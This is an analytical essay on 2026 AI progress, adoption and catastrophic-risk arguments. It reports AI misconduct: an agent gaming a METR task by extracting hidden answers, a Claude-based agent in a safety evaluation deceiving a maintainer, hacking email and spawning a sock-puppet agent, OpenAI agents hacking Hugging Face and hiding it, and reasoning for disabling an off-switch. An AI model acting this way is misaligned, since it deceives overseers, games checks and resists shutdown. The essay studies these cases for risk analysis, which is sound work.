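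The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests more specifically, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because coding agents were still too weak in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, nostalgebraist argues, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024.

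Epoch AI's public scores show slight signs of a second, much smaller acceleration. The leading score rose by 6.0 points in the seven months from OpenAI's o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, then by 5.5 points in less than four months to GPT-5.4 Pro. But each score could be off by about two points. If Gemini's true score were two points higher, the two rates would be almost the same.

METR's unreleased models make a lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress look more likely than a single leap followed by a return to the old rate. They don't show whether AI research assistance or a better training method caused the change. The 80% estimate therefore depends heavily on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

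### OpenAI's fall in prediction error

On 22 November OpenAI released a second kind of data, its models' pretraining loss, which is their average error in predicting text before any later training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. He thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

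*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), examines the 13 models in OpenAI's record, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to grow by about 2% a year on average and now grows by 17%. Ordinary scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because each further increase in computing power should reduce loss by less.

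The sevenfold figure exaggerates the change in OpenAI's research, mainly because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they appeared almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reasoning and other training after pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and released the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president had described the March 2026 model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If the improvement since 2022 had been steady, loss would have fallen by about 0.05 a year. The recent pace is roughly three times that, which is still fast but much less so than the sevenfold figure suggests.

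A change in measurement may also have contributed. In 2024, starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, earlier progress would look slower than it was. But the change can't explain why loss began to fall faster in 2026, two years later.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend and the capability indexes did not. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until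 someone explains the mismatch, the loss data are better evidence of a breakthrough in pretraining at OpenAI than of a general acceleration.

### Better methods or more computers?

Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had usually been too high.

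This makes a software loop more plausible, because AI researchers could improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a finished training method needs fairly little computing power but finding it takes a great many experiments. In that case, computing power limits the search, and figures for the final training run are a poor guide to how close that limit is.

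Davidson draws a similar conclusion from METR's assessment. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The speed-up doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

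### Can AI tell good research from bad?

Labs could get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. If an AI needed only half as much experimental computing power as expert researchers to answer the same questions, its lab's computers would do the work of twice as many. In the model, this would raise the limit on effort.

Choosing a research programme takes a different skill from running experiments. An AI that runs small experiments can learn from a disappointing result and change course. To decide which large, expensive project to fund, it has to predict from a description which one will succeed. A good experimenter could fail at this, just as a good chess player might be poor at predicting which young players will become champions.

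Narayanan and his colleagues studied AI agents doing open-ended research and found that the agents had limited creativity and judgement. He accepts that developers may overcome these limitations in the near future. Epoch AI saw similar weaknesses when it gave models its own staff's research tasks. If the weaknesses last, AI may soon run most experiments while people still decide what to research.

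### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the most thorough sceptical treatment, disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. Thorstad argues that this would require exceptionally fast growth for an exceptionally long time, and that anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. He expects the growth to stop for several reasons: good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power often bring only small gains in performance.

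Computer chips are a well-known example of new ideas getting harder to find. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

The example shows that β is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than λ. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If denser chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, the model would predict rapid acceleration. They did not, and Thorstad's point about performance explains one way the loop can fail, since a chip with twice the density doesn't do twice the research.

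The new evidence challenges his case most at that link. Davidson infers from METR's assessment that each gain on the capability index brought far more research labour than he had expected. But he calls the case for an intelligence explosion far from overwhelming and thinks it "could still go either way".

Thorstad's main conclusion still holds given the data. One company's progress may have doubled in speed, which is much less than sustained growth over several orders of magnitude. But people who expect acceleration can now more easily meet his demand for evidence, because they have a measured example, even if they disagree about its cause. His conclusion also offers limited reassurance about the near term, since growth could stop far short of a singularity and still fit several years of progress into one.

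The AI researcher Lambert (2026) takes a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, though he expected at least a year of rapid progress at the leading companies.

### Is delegating tasks the same as automating research?

Narayanan doubts that automating tasks is enough to automate research. People had predicted an intelligence explosion based on an Anthropic chart showing how much of its work the company had handed to AI. In September 2026, Narayanan replied that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, guarantee faster progress or start a self-improving loop.

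Narayanan's example is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over any research task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving researchers the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

Anthropic's numbers fit this account. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls that October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast.

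The last two figures can both be true. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 55 days' worth of the work 12 times as fast. The project would then take about 50 days, making it about twice as fast overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 45 days. Any large further gain would have to come from speeding up or automating the work that people still do.

The staff figures are weak evidence in any case. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research complained in April that Anthropic had published an earlier productivity estimate without saying what it had asked employees. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that another staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially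 before automating all of it.

That criticism also applies to part of Narayanan's argument. He is right that people still slow the process, but METR's findings suggest that delegation can speed up progress anyway, at least on tasks with clear answers. His doubt about what counts as progress is harder to answer. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He also fears that researchers who all rely on similar AI models will end up with similar ideas, a problem that a benchmark wouldn't detect for years.

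Narayanan also values the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks regulators should focus on preventing a fully closed loop. This qualifies his scepticism, because the bottleneck is only a temporary safeguard if companies can remove it and have a commercial reason to do so.

### What measurements in 2027 could settle

Either a feedback loop or a one-time improvement in training could explain a single rise in speed, so the next change will be more informative. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models should keep improving at about their present rate even as AI takes over more of the research. If a loop with λ greater than β is running, the rate should climb to three or four times the old one. METR could probably detect a fourfold increase with its current methods, but it would struggle to tell a doubling from a tripling because the estimate depends so much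 on the analysis.

OpenAI's loss curve is a quicker check. If gw's account is correct, the decline in loss will slow as the backlog of delayed research runs out. Another year of decline at 0.156 or more would be hard to explain by the backlog. Comparable data from several companies would also show whether progress speeds up wherever AI does more of the research.

Companies could help test the effect of computing power by reporting their spending on experiments separately from their spending on final training runs. Faster progress with the same experimental budget and a stable research staff would be strong evidence that AI was responsible. A lab could test research judgement by asking models and staff to predict which planned experiments will succeed, then comparing their predictions with the results.

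These measurements can't reveal a limit that research has not yet reached. A lab may have enough chips at twice its old speed but run short at five times. Even at that limit, it would make five years' progress at the old rate in one year. Sceptics who argue that scarce computing power will prevent a sudden jump therefore need to show that the limit is low, because a high one would leave people very little time to test each new generation of AI before the next arrived.

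## Why might very capable AI change the world slowly, and would that keep it safe?

Even if AI companies make five years' progress in one year, hospitals and factories may take decades to reorganize around the results. Narayanan and Kapoor base their general view of AI's future on this gap between progress and adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world gradually while people stayed in control. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, so their view does not depend on whether new models are impressive or disappointing.

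### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages, each with its own speed. The table is based on Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
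| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much it helps users | Reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and habits change slowly |

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why hospitals are cautious. It seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance. Most still used decades-old statistical methods.

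Average accuracy can also hide how reliable a system is. An agent that is right 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, so a company can safely hand those over. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he reported that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

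Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they put power wherever it was needed and rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also changed how they hired and trained workers. This took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

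### What a bottleneck does to output

The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up any job, including AI research. If AI instantly does 80 hours' worth of a 100-hour job, people still have to do the other 20, so in 100 hours they can finish five jobs instead of one. In general, if AI instantly does a share *p* of the work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *p*) times its original level. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. On that estimate, instant coding would raise their output by at most half. The rest of their time goes on deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it.

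This arithmetic limits change, but the limit can be very high. If output per hour grows by 2.1% a year, a fivefold rise takes 77 years, so a fivefold rise in a decade would be extraordinarily fast. The limit rises quickly as the human share of the work shrinks, to tenfold when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold at 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the human share to stay large because people will move to new tasks, above all specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They admit that companies will always be tempted to cut out this supervision, but they expect the resulting errors to be bad for business.

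Waiting is another bottleneck. Narayanan says that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. If finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes ten, finding it instantly would cut the total only from 15 years to ten. However, companies might test many more drugs at once, so the number of new treatments could grow much faster than the wait for each one shrinks.

### Why intelligence might not bring power

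Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. An AI becomes dangerous only if its abilities give it power over things that matter, such as money, machinery or computer networks. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will gain such power, and so try to give them the right aims, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining that power.

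Most of their proposed controls therefore lie outside the model. For example, a hospital could give a bill-paying agent access to only one account. The hospital could also require a person to approve each new supplier, block payments above a certain size, make transfers reversible for a day, and use separate software to watch for unusual patterns. These controls would work whatever the agent was trying to do, as long as it couldn't get around them. An agent very good at hacking might defeat several at once.

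They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who use AI tools. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that chess is different, because a human partner can hardly improve on the program's moves. Their confidence in human control depends on most important activities being unlike chess. If hacking or military planning turned out to be like chess, a person supervising the AI would have to trust its judgement or lose to someone who did.

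### From 2025 to STABL

The view has changed most on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan qualified the main claim itself, saying that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

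He still denies that such a break would automatically bring other advances with it. He distinguishes between self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence, which people often treat as one achievement, and argues that none of them automatically leads to another. He thinks AI that can transform the economy is already here, since today's models could do it over a couple of decades even if they never improved.

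In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they make measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement one of their four research aims. In their first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The exception in Narayanan's keynote matters more because METR found, the same month, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

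The founders also call bottlenecks only the "starting point" of analysis. In medicine, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and how regulators could work differently. This is a sensible aim, but it means they hope to remove some of the delays their forecast depends on.

### Do the 2026 figures fit?

The original essay cited an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. This use raised productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. If people used AI for 20% of their work hours with the same benefit, productivity would be 5% higher. Spread over five years, that would add about one percentage point to annual growth, which is a noticeable increase.

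No effect that large is visible yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those estimates measure the effects of investing in AI rather than the benefits of using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

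Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these figures, but the figures aren't strong evidence against their opponents' view. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff in 2028 would also expect ordinary economic statistics in 2026.

The evidence on adoption is harder to interpret. More than a billion people use AI, but many may use it only occasionally. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The guide's general point still holds that making a technology available doesn't mean people will use it.

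Personal agents complicate this distinction. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for a rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Many of them may hardly use it, but an agent with access to somebody's email and bank card can do damage on its first day, long before it makes anyone more productive. Economic statistics are therefore a poor measure of how much power people have given to agents.

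Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, and they called the speed of adoption a key thing to watch. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, challenges this prediction. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is rapidly becoming integral to how America's critical infrastructure works, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. The risk depends on what the AI does, since drafting a power company's reports is much safer than controlling its grid. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about a survey that found most American doctors used AI. Those uses included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

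### Does slow change mean safe change?

Slow adoption makes accidents easier to correct. Cruise, a driverless car company, expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence while such cars were still rare, and it fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems in general to have to prove themselves in minor roles before anyone trusts them with major ones. Such tests are less reassuring if a misaligned system might behave well only until it has power, which slow adoption does not rule out.

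Slow adoption also protects against only part of the danger. AI companies can use a new model for their own research before any customer has it, so slow-moving hospitals and regulators don't delay that use. OpenAI's agents were able to hack Hugging Face in July 2026 without any other company first reorganizing its work around AI. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, a large omission in an argument about catastrophe, on the grounds that the subject involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis.

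Slow adoption also doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their argument about jobs but not their view of safety. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that the two arguments are separate, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it.

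Resilience means strengthening the places where an attack would do its damage. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Governments can require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and can track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. In computing, Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that for years have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became central to defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

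They think nonproliferation, the alternative to resilience, would fail to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. They argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, and that a single breakthrough in lowering the cost of training could defeat the policy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner also prefers to prepare for a dangerous ability before it spreads. She calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer".

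Slow adoption affects defenders too. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for scheduling may take just as long to adopt it for security, while a criminal can try a new model the day it appears. If a dangerous ability takes six months to spread and the hospital needs two years to replace its vulnerable software, the hospital is exposed for 18 months. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Resilience is a good policy, but so little of it exists that it is only a weak reason to think near-term risk is small.

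Narayanan and Kapoor want to make powerful AI widely available so that no company or government controls too much of it. This policy may conflict with other protections. They concede in their 2025 essay that it could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong about whether one is possible. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect AI to improve itself rapidly, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that outside controls are enough without alignment.

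### Speed and direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective. Its supporters expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, superintelligence soon afterwards, and a radically changed world shortly after that. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks even their strongest arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual. In his view, this would change the speed and scale of the predictions but not their direction. He also considers none of the arguments conclusive, so he thinks society should plan for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

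His description fits the economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they too expect machines to increasingly take over today's work. It fits the rest less well, because they deny that greater ability has to bring AI greater power, which is a disagreement about direction. But Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that human control was "not guaranteed" and would take hard work and new policies, so he presents human control as a goal as well as a forecast.

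The speed of change matters a great deal to the risk over the next five years, because a change that took 30 years would leave most of its dangers until later. But a sceptic who expects such a slow change still has to explain how people will remain in control at the end of it.

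## Would an AI with human-level ability be likely to cause a catastrophe?

Whether people stay in control depends on what capable AI systems aim at and how fast society adopts them. People who fear a catastrophe argue that ordinary training can accidentally produce harmful aims, that power is useful for almost any aim, and that a capable system would be hard to correct. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that AI systems have such aims or could act on them against determined opposition.

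### How training could produce the wrong aims

In Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano argued that AI is dangerous. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), they called that method a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people.

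Suppose developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model might learn to write correct programs, or it might learn to do whatever makes the tests pass. As long as the tests catch every error, both habits earn the same reward, so training favors neither. If the tests have a gap, exploiting it may be easier than solving the problem, in which case training strengthens the habit of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it extracted hidden source code containing the answer to one of METR's tasks.

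Christiano's example was more alarming. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. It also hacked the maintainer's email. The agent deceived the maintainer because that helped with the task, and nothing in this account suggests that it sought power for its own sake.

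Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a strategic planner will usually have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with most objectives. Staying switched on is a simple example. Suppose an agent would finish its task 95% of the time if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off first, so its overall chance of success is 76%. Disabling the switch raises that chance to 95%. A system whose only goal is to finish the task therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

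More intelligence might make an AI safer by helping it understand what people mean. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a much smarter one would realize that the person wanted a better world for people to live in. But an AI could understand what someone meant without caring about it, and Hinton thinks today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have. He expects that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, because that would be the way to get things done.

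Carlsmith notes that contamination from a leaking nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or work against the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking AI would. In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano described how an AI might do this. The AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

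An agent can have a reason to seek power without seeking it, which is the weak point in this reasoning. The calculation about the switch assumes an agent that cares only about its task. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things or fear the consequences. Developers can try to train similar restraint into a model. Carlsmith accepts that this undermines the popular argument that a more intelligent AI would control the fate of humans, as humans control the fate of less intelligent chimpanzees. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people design and train AI. Chimpanzees are also much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

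### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
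| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

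Two possibilities account for most of the chance of avoiding catastrophe in this estimate. One, at 35%, is that nobody can build such systems by 2070. The other, at 31%, is that people can build them and want to, but building safe ones is not much harder than building unsafe ones. AI's recent successes in mathematics, software and hacking have made the first possibility much less reassuring. Yet even if the first premise, that such systems can be built by 2070, were certain and the other five stayed the same, the estimated risk would rise only to about 8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other premises.

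He called the original figure "highly-unstable". Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to just under 2%. The estimate also covers almost half a century. A 5% risk over that time averages about half a percentage point every five years, though most of the danger would come after powerful systems arrived.

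### Does multiplying make the answer too small?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number "much too low". A common objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that dividing a claim into many steps lowers the answer, whatever the evidence. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 80% can't get above about 26% with six steps, or about 11% with ten.

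People may also forget to revise the probabilities of later steps once they assume that earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a catastrophe requires four steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. The right answer is about 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the later steps are more likely too.

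The objection is about careless estimates, not the multiplication itself. Carlsmith made each probability depend on the earlier premises. In an online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he agreed that the objection raised a real question, but replied that failing to split a claim into premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

The same method can also produce a high estimate of risk. A pessimist could list five things that must go right for humanity to survive, such as developers finding a reliable training method and every major company using it. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five go right is only 59%, which puts the risk at 41%. That conclusion depends on survival needing all five, just as Carlsmith's low figure depends on catastrophe needing all six premises. If someone gets very different answers from the two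 kinds of list, that mainly shows they don't yet have a firm opinion.

### Who is alarmed, and over what period?

Christiano's forecasts are among the most urgent from anyone so senior. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the big decisions on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition from the first of Christiano's Toronto lectures. He thinks many people, though not necessarily everyone, would probably die during or soon after a takeover.

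In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Hubinger wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

| Who | What might happen | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Closer to 10% than to 1% | One year from November 2026 |
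| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years from November 2026 |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Ten years from September 2026 |
| Carlsmith | Misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity | More than 10% (2022 estimate) | Up to 2070 |

These numbers are much further apart than they look because they cover different periods. If the risk is constant, a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Some of the difference arises because the estimates are for different outcomes, since humanity could survive a takeover.

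In his Toronto remarks, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of it to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, but he gave no probability of catastrophe. The title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. It could be true even if nobody builds a superintelligence for fifty years, so it is not by itself a near-term forecast.

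Christiano's short timescale comes from his expectations about progress. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if companies did not slow down, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and a significantly more than 10% risk of a takeover in the same year. If a takeover that early would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that a superintelligence would have at least a 30% chance of taking over. Someone who agreed with him about that, but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1%, would get a takeover risk of well under 1%.

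*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member bases his view partly on hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month, and partly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Both are good evidence of fast progress, but mathematics is unusually easy to check, and a one-time improvement in training might explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. The evidence doesn't yet justify much confidence that a superintelligence is a year away, though it makes a probability close to zero hard to defend.

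### LeCun's case: people built it badly

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are deeply worried about AI, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not. He told Forlini in October 2026 that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents and isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He doubts that language models can become generally intelligent, and he blames the incidents on bad design and poor supervision. According to 박, he said in Seoul that month that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers and that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

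LeCun is right that much safety work is ordinary engineering. An agent with no way out of its sandbox can't attack another company, whatever its goal. The comparison with jets is also partly fair, because flying became very safe even though aircraft are complicated and early ones often crashed.

But engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes, and a successful AI takeover would leave nobody in a position to correct the mistake. LeCun can answer that AI develops gradually, so small failures will come first and show engineers what to fix. The incident at Hugging Face looks like such a warning. However, a preventable failure is still dangerous if the people responsible keep failing to prevent it, and Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which took place after it had added safeguards in response to the first attack.

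LeCun says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, but that also explains only part of what happened. According to Hinton, the agents were told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so hacking was close to their assignment. He says they also conspired to deceive the human researchers and hide what they had done. Better sandboxes might have contained that deception, but would not explain why the agents attempted it.

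Christiano and LeCun agree that the companies' security is poor but draw opposite conclusions from it. LeCun opposes a slowdown, while Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he estimates would take at least months and perhaps a year. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. Without better security, he thinks, a company that later slows down for safety could find that a rival has stolen its methods and overtaken it. In practice, the two disagree about whether companies will learn to contain their models before the models become capable enough for containment to matter.

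### Marcus's case: no motive and no means

Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, so his argument does not depend on machines remaining less intelligent than people. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would have to explain how that motive, combined with great intelligence, would lead to everyone's death, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt he knows, but finds its account of how AI might kill everyone unconvincing. He also thinks that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how wars work and underestimate humanity.

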